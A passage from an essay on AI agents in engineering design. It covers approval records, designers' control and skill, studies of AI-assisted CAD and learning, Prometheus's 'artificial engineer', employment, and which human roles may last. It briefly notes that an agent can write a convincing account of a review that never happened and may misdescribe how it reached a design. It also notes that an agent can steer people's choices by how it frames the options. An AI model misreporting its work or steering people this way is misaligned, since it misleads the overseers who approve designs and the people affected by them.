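- the exact files approved, the conditions of use, and the approver's name, signature and date
- later revisions, complaints and failures

In the entry on conditions of use, the approver might write that the approval covers brick walls but not plasterboard. The approver should write the entry on questions and doubts personally, because an agent can produce a convincing account of a review that never took place. The approver should also be careful with an agent's explanation of its own design, since it may not describe how the agent arrived at the shape. The stent agent's records are more useful here, because the agent had to predict each result before the simulation ran, and anyone can compare the prediction with the result.

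A complete log of an agent's work may run to thousands of pages, so the record needs a short summary that points to the evidence. The firm should keep the log and the summary for as long as someone could bring a claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, that period is generally ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. The record may count against the firm in court if it shows that someone ignored a warning, but if the firm withholds it, the court can presume a defect.

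The approval should also apply to only one version of the design. Under NCEES's rules, a digital signature must become invalid if anyone changes the data in the signed document. If an agent trims the bracket arm by half a millimetre after approval, an engineer has to review and sign the design again.

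## Keeping designers' control, understanding and skill

An engineer who signs off on a bracket after every change must be able to judge each new version. That takes control over the work, an understanding of the design and enough skill to spot a mistake. All three can weaken even as the designs improve. Few people train for years just to approve shapes they can't explain, so all three also matter to designers for their own sake.

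### Control, the feeling of control and understanding

A designer has actual control when changing an instruction changes the design in the way they intended. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) defines the sense of agency as "the feeling of being in control of one's own actions and their outcomes". Understanding means knowing why the design is as it is, well enough to predict what a change would do.

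A designer can feel in control of a design, influence it, or understand it without doing the other two. Suppose an agent offers an engineer three bracket arms that differ only in how rounded their corners are. The engineer picks one and may feel in charge, although the choice hardly matters. Another engineer sets the loads and limits, leaves the agent running overnight, and feels the next morning that it did everything, although those settings ruled out most possible designs. A third can get a stiffer arm whenever they ask for one, but doesn't know why the agent added a rib.

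A firm therefore has to check each of them differently:

| | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Actual control | The designer describes a change, requests it and compares the result with the description |
| Sense of agency | The designer rates how much in charge the work felt |
| Understanding | Before a simulation runs, the designer predicts which part will fail first and what a thicker arm would change |

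Wang and Pushkarna draw on earlier research to argue that people's sense of agency does not reliably match what they contributed. They also distinguish ownership, the feeling that a work is one's own, from authorship, the willingness to claim public credit for it.

### Learning to use AI-based CAD tools

*Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how trained designers with at least two years of CAD experience used AI-based CAD tools for the first time. Seven used Generative Design, a feature of Autodesk's Fusion 360 that combines topology optimisation with evolutionary search, to design a mounting bracket for a ship's engine. Seven, including one who also did the first task, used a research tool, SimuLearn, to design a bicycle bottle holder from a shape-changing plastic.

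Engine brackets were familiar work, but only one of the seven designers produced a bracket that met both the structural and the shape requirements. Another designer's bracket fitted but was too weak, and the other five failed on both counts. The successful designer was a 19-year-old student with no industry experience, while two people with more than 30 years in industry failed. Seven people are too few to show that experience doesn't help, but knowing about brackets was clearly not enough to meet the requirements.

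One cause was that when a designer selected several bolt holes, the software applied the full load to each hole instead of dividing it among them. Someone who entered 12,000 newtons for three holes was designing for 36,000, and got a needlessly bulky bracket. Most of the designers said aloud that they weren't sure how the load would be distributed, but only a few found out.

The successful designer had the most control over the result but did not feel in control. They had used boxes to keep material out of certain areas, but the algorithm squeezed material through the gaps. "I was making things to satisfy the software", the designer said afterwards. Another didn't dare to adjust a finished shape, knowing that the software had optimised it for the loads. A third couldn't believe a reported safety factor of five, and the bracket they submitted did turn out to be too weak.

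Nobody in the study designed the bracket without AI, so the study can't show how much of the failure was due to the tools. Among the more successful designers, some tried extreme settings early on to learn how the tool behaved, and some sketched the forces on the part and explained them to themselves.

In a follow-up, *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting people to do this helps. They gave the engine bracket task to 20 mechanical engineers who were new to generative AI tools. Some worked alone, and others had a voice assistant played by a person. One version of the assistant only asked questions, such as why the software might have produced a certain shape. Another helped with planning and asked for a diagram of the forces. In a third, experts from Autodesk gave whatever help they liked.

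The engineers with an assistant produced more feasible designs. Questions that made them imagine or sketch the part helped them work out its loads. But the questions helped less once someone had settled on a wrong assumption, and some engineers came to rely on the assistant too much. With 20 people split across four conditions, it's hard to tell which kind of help was best.

A calculation can reveal a wrong assumption that asking a question does not. The forces at a bracket's supports must add up to the load on it, so a total of 36,000 newtons would have immediately revealed the mistake about the bolt holes.

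### Confidence after good and bad advice

Designers also have to decide when to overrule an AI, and their confidence is a poor guide. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarises two experiments, one on truss design and one on chess positions, in which the AI's accuracy varied and could change without notice.

In the truss experiment, bad suggestions changed people's confidence in the AI, but good ones did not. Their self-confidence didn't respond to the AI's accuracy at first, but it fell when the accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved. In the chess experiment, bad advice lowered people's self-confidence, which drove their decisions to accept or reject suggestions. If less self-confident people accept more suggestions, a run of bad advice could leave them more willing to follow the next suggestion. The summary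 gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to know how strong this evidence is.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a randomised experiment on decisions outside design, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. The effect was smaller when people learned immediately whether each decision was right. A simulation can give engineers that kind of feedback about a design's strength, although the Carnegie Mellon designers also drew wrong conclusions from feedback. A firm could record how often each engineer is right to overrule the agent, which would be more useful than asking how sure the engineer felt.

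### When designers must satisfy a score

*Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 designers at a Japanese advertising company that has required its designers to work with an AI since 2020. Experiments, by contrast, last a few hours. The AI gives each online advert a single score that predicts how well it will perform. Designers must revise each advert until it scores higher than the best one already running in the project, and they typically finish nine a day.

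Many found the score reassuring. One compared it to a seal of approval, and another felt braver about presenting bold ideas that had scored well. But ten of the 12 complained about the time they spent making small adjustments to reach a winning score. The AI didn't explain its scores, so they had to guess what to change. One designer lost all trust in it when a picture of the Earth exploding scored highly in a campaign aimed at women.

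With the score, designers also had less need to explain their work. One had stopped asking colleagues for their opinions. When the sales team asked why an advert looked the way it did, designers could answer that it had a winning score. This was convenient, but one designer who did it worried that "AI is doing part of the thinking that designers should be doing". One of the most experienced designers said that feedback from the AI alone didn't help people get better at the job.

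These designers lost much of their control to the company's rule rather than to the AI, because the company could have treated the same score as advice. An engineering firm would make a similar choice if it let engineers submit only brackets lighter than the agent's. The interviews can't show whether anyone's skill declined. Most of the researchers work for the company that developed the AI, and a manager chose the interviewees.

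### Correcting the AI before it generates anything

Designers can have more influence if they correct an AI's interpretation of a request before it produces a design. Wang and Pushkarna built the Proactive Co-Creator, which makes images, stories and videos, to let people do this. They wanted to keep people from fixating on the first polished result, a problem they call anchoring.

The user types a request, and the system shows its interpretation as an editable diagram. Solid borders mark things the user mentioned, and dashed borders mark things the AI added. If the request is for a party of cats, the AI might add a table or, at the setting that gives it the most initiative, a disco ball. The system also asks questions, each with three to five possible answers and a button that leaves the decision to the AI. The user can then check the rewritten request before the system generates anything.

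Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried it for 30 minutes. They rated its effect from 1 (diminished) through 3 (no change) to 5 (augmented):

| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control | 3.89 |
| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship | 2.75 |

All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did, but half felt little ownership of what they had made. One had chosen from the system's options at every step and by the end was no longer sure the result was what they had wanted.

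These ratings come from a handful of people comparing the system with other tools from memory. All the ratings, including the one for control, record what people felt. Nobody tested whether the results matched people's intentions better.

The idea should be easier to test in engineering. Before drawing a bracket, an agent could list its assumptions, such as a brick wall, a load straight down and one person holding the rail. An engineer could change "brick" to "plasterboard" in a few seconds instead of discovering the mistake after a night of simulations. But designers form some intentions only after seeing a proposal. Schön's architecture student couldn't have asked for child-sized nooks before the sloping site produced them, so designers need to correct the agent again after the first proposal.

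### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. In the industrial processes she wrote about, engineers automate work partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that no one has worked out how to automate. Operators then have to watch for rare faults, which people do badly, and take over when the automation fails, when they may be out of practice.

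Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by running it manually. The plant depends on their skill, which the next generation cannot acquire in the same way. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice.

An engineer who reviews an agent's brackets today probably learned what stresses to expect by designing brackets. A graduate who has only ever reviewed them may not notice that 10 gigapascals is an implausible stress for a steel part. Reviewers have more time than Bainbridge's operator, who may have only minutes to act. They can wait a day, ask a colleague or hang a weight on the bracket, but only once they suspect that something is wrong.

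### Design students with ChatGPT

If future reviewers learn their trade with AI, its effect on students matters. Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026), in *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, studied 35 students of user experience design at the start of a course project. Over two weeks, each had to develop three concepts without generative AI and then three with ChatGPT. The students rated the experience from 1 to 5, and these are the median ratings:

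| Rating | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in having had creative ideas | 4 | 3 |
| Confidence in design choices | 4 | 3 |
| Creative stimulation | 4 | 3 |
| Absorption in the work | 4 | 3 |
| Energy | 3 | 2 |
| Usefulness of the concepts | 4 | 3 |

Ratings of engagement also fell, although the median stayed at 3. The students had lost confidence, but two professional designers who rated the 214 concepts without knowing which had involved ChatGPT found no significant difference in creativity. Three of the five students the researchers interviewed struggled to explain parts of the concepts they had developed with ChatGPT.

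The students always used ChatGPT second, so they may have been tired or have used up their best ideas by then. Tiredness would explain the drop in energy particularly well. They also used the outdated GPT-3.5, and 30 of them mostly asked it for a complete concept, which is only one way of using it. Krajcer and colleagues hypothesise that low confidence and reliance on AI could reinforce each other. The experiment measured confidence over a fortnight but did not measure skill.

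*To Use or to Refuse?* (Willems, Khan et al., 2025) describes a 13-week course at the Singapore University of Technology and Design in which deciding whether to use AI was part of the lesson. About 500 first-year engineering and architecture students took the course. Teams had to consider whether AI had acted as a tool, a teammate or neither. One team made the visible parts of its product by hand because AI designs looked generic. Another gave the same prompts to several language models and looked for mistakes where their answers disagreed.

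These are sensible habits, but the evidence comes from 13 team logs and eight competition entries. The course must have had at least 100 teams, and those that kept logs did so in return for money towards AI subscriptions. Nobody tested what the students could do without AI. One team of beginners reported that AI had helped them debug their code, but they could have fixed it this way without learning to debug.

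Direct knowledge of a place may help students more than a general habit of doubt. *SuperSkillsStack* (Huang and Poon, 2026) analysed the reflections of 80 student teams who could choose whether to use AI. Teams used what they had observed on site to detect errors in AI suggestions. Students who write about their own judgement for a course have a reason to present it well. The finding is still plausible, because nobody can tell from a text prompt that a bathroom wall is plasterboard.

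### Randomised trials of learning with AI

Randomised trials give better evidence about skill, but the recent ones concern programming, school mathematics and conversation rather than the design of physical products. The closest to engineering is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 software developers completed two short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the concepts.

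The developers with AI scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster on average. Shen and Tamkin think the others learned more because they ran into errors and had to solve them. They also watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant:

| Way of using the AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Have it write the code, then ask questions to understand it | 86% | 24 min |
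| Ask for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Ask only about concepts | 65% | 22 min |
| Have it write everything | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Start alone, then hand over more and more | 35% | 22 min |
| Have it find and fix errors repeatedly | 24% | 31 min |

The difference between the two halves is a causal effect, because access to AI was assigned at random. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the differences in the table are not causal effects, because the developers chose how to use the AI. More curious developers, for example, may both ask more questions and do better in quizzes. Some of the six groups must also have been very small, since only 26 people had AI.

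Other trials suggest that AI's effect on skill depends heavily on how it helps. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one with about a thousand school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% in a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and coached them, and their skill improved by almost one standard deviation.

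*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three kinds of help for 54 people learning to code. One group had an ordinary AI assistant. The other two had assistants that did not give complete solutions, and one of these groups also had a workbench for running and fixing code. The group with the workbench learned the most, regardless of how much its members knew at the start. Withholding answers may therefore help learners less than giving them a way to try things out themselves. For a junior engineer, a simulation could serve as the workbench, and the agent could ask questions about the results.

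A firm should also be careful about judging juniors by the work they do with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. Those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute in the last phase, against 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the difference doesn't prove that the AI held them back. But people consistently scored higher with AI than they then did alone.

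### Four ways to protect control and skill

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the AI's reading of the brief early | Control | Ratings by eight people | Answering questions, and being steered by ready-made answers |
| Explain a design before approving it | Understanding | Better brackets among 20 engineers, and a pattern among programmers | Time on every design |
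| Work unaided first | Independent ideas, some practice | Indirect | A later start, and fixation on one's own idea |
| Rotate unaided work | Skill | Indirect | Slower and sometimes worse work |

Having engineers explain a design is the practice with the best support from engineering, and it also helps them meet their duty to review. The explanation has to be the engineer's own, because an AI agent can write a fluent one in seconds. Asking the engineer to predict how the design will behave makes understanding harder to fake. If the engineer predicts that an arm will fail at the wall and the simulation shows it failing at the tip, the disagreement is worth investigating. This would take too long for fifty small brackets a week, so a firm could ask for explanations only for new kinds of part and a random sample of the rest.

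Correcting the brief early takes so little effort that it's worth doing even on weak evidence. The agent should ask some questions without suggesting answers, because one participant who was given ready-made options wasn't sure they had got what they wanted.

Working unaided first makes most sense when designers are choosing a concept, because that is when seeing an AI image early can do the most damage. None of these studies tested whether working unaided first preserves skill. Junior designers may also get stuck or practise a mistake, so someone has to review their unaided attempt afterwards.

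Bainbridge suggested something like rotation, with operators running the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practising on a simulator if that isn't possible. For an engineer, the equivalent of a simulator is an old job with a known result. The engineer designs the part again without the agent and compares it with the one the firm built, so a poor design harms nobody. If a bracket takes eight hours by hand and one hour with an agent, designing one a month by hand takes seven extra hours, about 4% of working time. That seems reasonable for people who approve designs, but harder to justify for someone who will never review one.

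### Skills that may not be worth keeping

The case for keeping these skills depends on whether they are worth the time. Engineers no longer use slide rules, and few would want to bring back the drawing board. Shen and Tamkin partly accept this objection. They left code writing out of their quiz because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less than high-level design.

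One way to decide which skills designers should keep is to ask whether a skill helps them notice that the AI is wrong or work out what to ask it for. Remembering where commands are in a CAD program doesn't help with either. Estimating the stress in a bracket arm takes about a minute and can reveal that a simulation is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

A stronger version of the objection is that AI reviewers will soon find such errors better than people do, making human checking obsolete. That may well happen for routine parts, and a human check that catches nothing isn't worth keeping. But a firm should measure this before it stops training people, for instance by planting known flaws and comparing what the AI and the engineers find. It should also consider how long a lost skill would take to recover. An engineer can relearn a CAD command in an afternoon, but a feel for how metal parts bend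 and break probably takes years. That feel may even come from the routine work that agents now do, and none of these experiments followed anyone long enough to find out.

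## What roles may remain for human designers

Whether junior engineers should spend years learning how metal parts bend and break depends on what work will be left for them. There are four main predictions about that work. Engineers may continue to create every design, using AI as a tool. People and AI may work as partners. People may set the goals and judge the results while AI does the designing. Or AI may take over all of engineering.

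### Four views of the designer's future

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is a leading advocate of AI as an instrument. In a 2020 paper on human-centred AI, he argued that technology can combine "high levels of human control and high levels of computer automation". A digital camera sets the focus and exposure, for example, but the photographer decides what to photograph and gets the credit. On this view, an engineer who sets the loads for a bracket and rejects the unsafe arms is its author, even if an agent picks every dimension. The view makes responsibility easy to assign, which is probably why licensing boards favour it. It fits less well when the agent supplies the main idea. If an engineer asks for a better rail and the agent proposes a floor-to-ceiling pole, the engineer may be responsible for the pole but didn't think of it.

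In *The Architecture Machine* (1970), the architect Nicholas Negroponte imagined a partnership in which dialogue between architect and computer would produce "ideas unrealizable by either conversant alone". The argument for this is that each contributes something different. The engineer has stood in the bathroom, while the agent can draw on hundreds of standards and try fifty shapes overnight. Negroponte's standard is demanding, because the pair has to do better than either could alone. On average, pairs in the pooled experiments on human–AI teams did not meet it, but they did when the people were better than the AI.

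Licklider's 1960 paper on symbiosis gives the classic statement of the view that people should direct and judge, in which they "set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations". The argument for this view is that goals have to come from people, because no fact about steel can settle whether a care home should spend its money on rails or on nurses. But a lot of work lies between setting goals and judging results. In the stent study, people also wrote the geometry parametrisation and the simulation set-up, and nobody knows how long agents will need that help. Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last forever. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and that people and machines could work together for 10 years or 500.

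The mathematician I. J. Good drew the more radical conclusion in 1965 that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The argument is general, so it also covers framing a problem, writing a set-up and comparing concepts. Anyone who thinks AI will never do one of these tasks has to explain what makes it different.

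### Prometheus and the artificial general engineer

Prometheus, a company run by Jeff Bezos and the physicist Vik Bajaj, is trying to build something close to the machine in Good's argument, at least for engineering. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation. In an interview with CNBC (2026), Bezos described the goal as "a set of tools that could actually do engineering, an artificial engineer", and both founders used the term "artificial general engineer". Bajaj said it had become possible to treat even a jet engine, from design to manufacturing, as a single AI problem.

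The founders argue that language models are not enough for engineering, because engineers work with shapes, assemblies and physical forces. Bezos told CNBC that reading a thousand books on gymnastics wouldn't make anyone a good gymnast. This is a reasonable argument against a language model working from text alone, but it is weaker against one that can use CAD and simulation, since a general-purpose language model with those tools redesigned the stent.

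Prometheus also needs data that isn't on the internet. At a conference held by the news company Semafor in November, Bezos gave the example of precision casting, in which experienced workers look for cracks in X-ray images and then add insulation to parts of the mould by trial and error. Many factories record none of this. *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reports that Prometheus therefore generates much of its training data with its own physics simulations. It uses neural networks in place of conventional simulation. These networks can be very fast, but they will probably also learn the mistakes of the simulations they were trained on.

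At the same conference, on 17 November 2026, Bezos described how much time the system saves. According to 宇航猿, Prometheus takes 12 hours to design an analog chip, a radio device or a valve, which used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026) also reports that the tools designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours. But *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they completed *simulations* for chips, radio equipment or valves in that time.

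If the 12 hours covers the whole design, the system did 60 to 180 months of engineers' work, roughly 365 to 550 times faster in calendar time. If it covers only the simulations, people may still have spent weeks on the requirements and the concept, and the comparison with a whole team's work is misleading. Bezos didn't settle this in his June interview with CNBC. He said Prometheus could run some simulations much faster than traditional techniques allow, but that it was too early to go into much detail.

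宇航猿 also describes a test by an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter. Given a single sentence, the system compared a four-rotor design, a fixed-wing design and one with two rotors turning in opposite directions on the same axis. It chose the last, which closely resembles the real helicopter, and calculated the blade width for the thin Martian atmosphere. It also wrote requirements and asked the engineer questions when the request was unclear, so it did some of the framing too. However, NASA's helicopter is famous, and the system may have learned the design during training. This makes the result less impressive than a good design for an unsolved problem.

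Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, has tested Prometheus's tools on two projects, but Prometheus has not announced a release date. One of its early researchers, speaking anonymously, doubted the idea of a general engineer because engineering is too broad. Mechanical, thermal, electromagnetic and chemical design do differ greatly, but a company could sell a system that designs valves and radios very well without settling whether it is general.

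### Whether faster design would employ more engineers

Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) suggests that the company's product looks like both a replacement and a copilot for engineers. The founders describe it as a copilot. "For Prometheus, the engineer is the customer", Bezos told CNBC, and Bajaj predicted that "we will have more engineers", because easier invention leads to new products and industries.

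Bezos also predicts a shortage of labour, partly for a different reason. He expects that if goods become much cheaper, some two-earner households will live on one income and some people will stop working overtime. That would reduce the number of people looking for work, but it doesn't show that anyone would still need engineers.

According to 宇航猿, Bezos argued in June that if inventing something costs a tenth as much, there will be more than ten times as many new opportunities. Even if he is right, the effect on jobs depends on how much human time each design still takes. Suppose designing a valve takes engineers 1,000 hours, and AI reduces this to 100. Ten times as many valve designs would keep the same engineers busy. If AI instead reduces their time to 10 hours, but the total cost falls only to a tenth because testing and computing remain expensive, ten times as many designs would take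 engineers just 100 hours in total, a tenth of the original time. The founders' prediction is therefore most plausible if the artificial engineer only partly succeeds.

Bezos gives the example of a team of a thousand people who spend more than ten years developing a new jet engine. If they could do it in one year, they would need about ten such projects every decade to stay employed. Airlines may not want a new engine every year, but the team could move to products that are too expensive to develop today.

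Faster design also doesn't speed up the rest of a project. Bajaj pointed out that engineers usually spend years building prototypes to prove that an engine works, and then have to manufacture it. Suppose an engine takes ten years, with three for design, five for proving the design and two for preparing the factory. If AI does the design in a day, the engine still takes seven years. Bezos hopes to shorten the other stages by simulating the physics and the manufacturing processes too, but regulators would have to accept simulations in place of some physical tests. Until they do, much of engineers' remaining work may be testing.

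### Interviews and employment data

These predictions all come from people selling a product, but interviews with designers show how existing tools have changed their work. In 2023 Jana Saadi and Maria Yang published interviews with six practising and student designers who used commercial generative design software. The designers put much of their effort into the inputs. They expressed the problem as constraints and changed the inputs after seeing the results, which taught them about the problem. Some used the software's shapes only as a guide for a part they then designed in the usual way.

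This is close to Licklider's division of labour, except that writing inputs is skilled technical work, and newer agents have begun to do it. The Japanese advertising designers who had to satisfy an AI's score had nearly the opposite arrangement, in which they still made the adverts and the AI did much of the judging. None of the four views predicts this, although a company can introduce it easily because a scoring program is often simpler to build than one that designs.

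The best-known employment evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed payroll records from the US company ADP. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The pattern was clearest among software developers and customer service workers. A similar fall in mechanical engineering would leave fewer people able to review designs later.

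Other data suggest otherwise. Also in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 occupations. These included software development but not mechanical engineering or drafting. Both studies also came out before the design agents of 2026, so they offer little evidence of how those agents will affect jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that architecture and engineering occupations would grow faster than average until 2034. This is also a forecast, but the bureau has no commercial interest in the outcome.

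Automation seems to have rarely eliminated whole occupations. The economist James Bessen found that of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. But most of the machines took over only some of a job's tasks, so this record is a poor guide to what will happen if AI learns to do them all.

A test of Bajaj's prediction would need to count drafters as well as engineers. If a firm with 20 engineers and 20 drafters adopts an agent that produces the drawings, lets all the drafters go and hires five more engineers, it has more engineers but 15 fewer people doing design work. Prometheus itself grew from about 150 employees in June to about 250 in November. That growth shows that building an artificial engineer takes people, but it doesn't show how many engineers Prometheus's customers will need.

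### Three grounds for a lasting role

A human role in design can last for any of three reasons. Humans may do the task better than AI. They may have the authority to decide, even if they are not better at it. Or people may value the work itself, or want something because a person made it.

The most common argument for keeping human designers is that they can do some things better than AI, but it is also the least secure argument. People know things that no design file contains. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and the casting workers who read X-rays are a good example. Such knowledge is hard to write down, but a machine may still be able to learn it. A designer whose job depends only on being better than AI therefore has to keep checking whether they still are.

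People can have authority over a design without being more capable than AI. The residents have a claim to decide about their bathroom because they live there, and the manager can refuse to pay for a rail. A licensed engineer's authority does depend indirectly on ability, because the state grants it only to people who have shown they are competent. If AI became much better at finding dangerous designs, the residents' claim would be as strong as before, but legislators might ask why the law still requires an engineer's signature.

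People can also continue to value human work after machines do it better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still play chess and watch tournaments. In engineering, the closest example is the mechanical watch. A cheap quartz watch keeps better time, yet people pay thousands of pounds for a mechanical one. The Swiss watch industry employed about 90,000 people in 1970, just over 30,000 by the mid-1980s and more than 60,000 again in 2023. Quartz was not the only reason for the fall, and many of today's employees don't make mechanical watches. Demand for craftsmanship helped the industry recover, but it didn't prevent the earlier job losses.

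In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found that people are more attracted to products described as handmade, partly because they imagine the maker put love into them. This matters more for a gift than for a hidden bracket. An engineer may love designing brackets, and that is a good reason to do it, but customers aren't obliged to pay for it.

### Which roles would survive a better AI

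The hardest test is to assume an AI that does every task better than any person, including interviewing residents and noticing when a problem needs reframing. No such system exists, but the assumption shows which roles depend only on ability:

| Role | Do people do it better now? | Do they have authority over it? | Do they value it? | With a better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Often, if they know the place | Yes, if they pay for the result or live with it | Some do | People decide, but AI can do the analysis |
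| Eliciting values | Perhaps, where trust matters | Yes, over what they themselves want | Some want a human listener | People answer, but AI can ask |
| Writing set-ups | For complicated parts | Only by delegation | A few do | Disappears, except as a hobby |
| Choosing | When the score leaves something out | Yes, where options serve different ends | Often | Survives for ends, but not for technical details |
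| Approving | Sometimes | Yes, by law for some work | Rarely | Survives if the law or the people affected insist |
| Making by hand | In some crafts | Over their own work | Yes | Survives where someone wants it |

Framing a problem and eliciting values each combine a job an AI could do with one it couldn't. An AI might be the first to suggest that a care home needs a pole instead of a rail, or that its real problem is too few nurses, but the manager and residents would still have to decide which problem to solve. An AI could also interview every resident in their own language without getting impatient, but it couldn't replace the residents as the people whose wishes count. Even if it predicted their answers correctly, they would still need to be asked, just as a doctor has to ask for a patient's consent to an operation even when certain the patient will agree.

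Writing simulation set-ups is the role human designers are least likely to keep. Physics determines how a bracket bends, so nobody has a right to decide it, and few people would miss entering the loads and supports. In a separate test in the stent study, five of the six language models could already write a working set-up for a simple bar. For complicated parts, engineers may keep this job for some time, but only while their set-ups are better than the models' or their checks find mistakes.

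Who should choose between two designs depends on how they differ. If one bracket is stronger, lighter and cheaper than another and looks the same, human preference doesn't affect the choice, and the better judge, human or AI, should make it. A firm that gives such choices to its engineers just to keep them involved will waste their time. But if one rail lets residents bathe alone and another makes it easier for a nurse to help, the choice belongs to the residents because it is about how they want to live, and letting an AI agent make it would take it away from them.

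Approving a design also involves two separate questions. The first is whether the bracket will hold, a factual question that the better AI would answer more accurately. The second is whether a one-in-a-million chance of failure is acceptable, which depends on what people are willing to risk and what they would get in return. Someone must also be accountable if the bracket fails, but that could be an insured company instead of an engineer. Engineers would keep signing off on designs only if people want an individual to be accountable or don't trust a company to judge its own AI.

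Making things by hand is the easiest role for people to keep because it doesn't have to be efficient. A resident who enjoys woodwork can carve a handle for the rail even if a machine would do it better. The handle still has to pass a load test to make sure it's safe.

Under the economic theory of comparative advantage, people might keep more work than the table implies. Suppose that in one hour an AI can write 100 set-ups or hold two good interviews, while an engineer can do one of either. The AI is better at both, but the firm gives up 50 set-ups for each interview the AI holds and only one for each interview the engineer holds. If the firm has a single AI system, it should let the engineer do the interviews.

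That argument depends on AI being scarce. If the firm can rent a second system for £2 an hour, it can get interviews for £1 each, so it has no reason to pay the engineer more than £1 an hour to do them. The language model in the final stent run cost about 56 US cents an hour, although it spent most of that time waiting for simulations. Comparative advantage may therefore leave people with useful work that doesn't pay enough to live on.

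### Authority without superior skill

The roles that pass the test depend heavily on authority, and an obvious objection is that this authority will become a formality. If the AI is better at every task, a person who overrules it will usually make the design worse, so a sensible person will stop overruling it. The sociologist Max Weber noticed a similar problem in government, where a minister facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts, and the officials protect their position by keeping what they know to themselves.

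Calling a design worse requires a standard, and the AI's skill doesn't give it the right to set one. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that the person who lives in a house can judge it better than the builder, and that "the guest will judge better of a feast than the cook". A resident who prefers a slightly heavier wooden rail has not made an engineering mistake. Clients have long directed architects who know far more about buildings than they do, and patients may refuse operations they couldn't perform themselves.

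I think this reply is right about ends, but it covers less than it may seem to.

Residents can't see a crack growing inside a bracket, so for such questions they have to rely on an engineer, an AI or a load test. People also form their goals partly by seeing what is possible, so whoever prepares the options has some power over those goals. If an agent shows residents three chrome rails and no pole, it has already made part of the decision for them.

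People therefore have real authority over ends only if they can refuse every option and still have a rail. They also need to understand the consequences, though not the calculations, and be able to get a second opinion from someone the agent's supplier doesn't control. Weber's minister has the same needs, and ministers who can question outside experts and replace their advisers are harder to manage.

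A firm can test whether residents' authority over a design has any effect. It could give the same AI agent two briefs, one from residents who want to bathe alone and one from residents who want a nurse beside them. If both groups get essentially the same bathroom, their wishes aren't influencing the design, even if they formally approve it. The exception is that a single design might suit both groups, which the residents could judge by trying a mock-up.

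Competition could still weaken this human authority. Consulting residents takes time, and a care home that skips it may be able to charge less. The better the AI gets at predicting what people will accept, the more tempting it will be to stop asking them. To last, human authority would need the backing of law, contracts or customers who insist on it.

None of this guarantees professional designers a job, because the people with the strongest claim to decide are those who pay for the design or live with it. But they may want help. A resident given a confident recommendation by an AI agent could use an adviser who knows how brackets fail, has no stake in the sale and can ask why the options did not include a pole. An engineer could do that work without being better than the AI at designing brackets, as long as the resident had a reason to trust the engineer more than a second AI.
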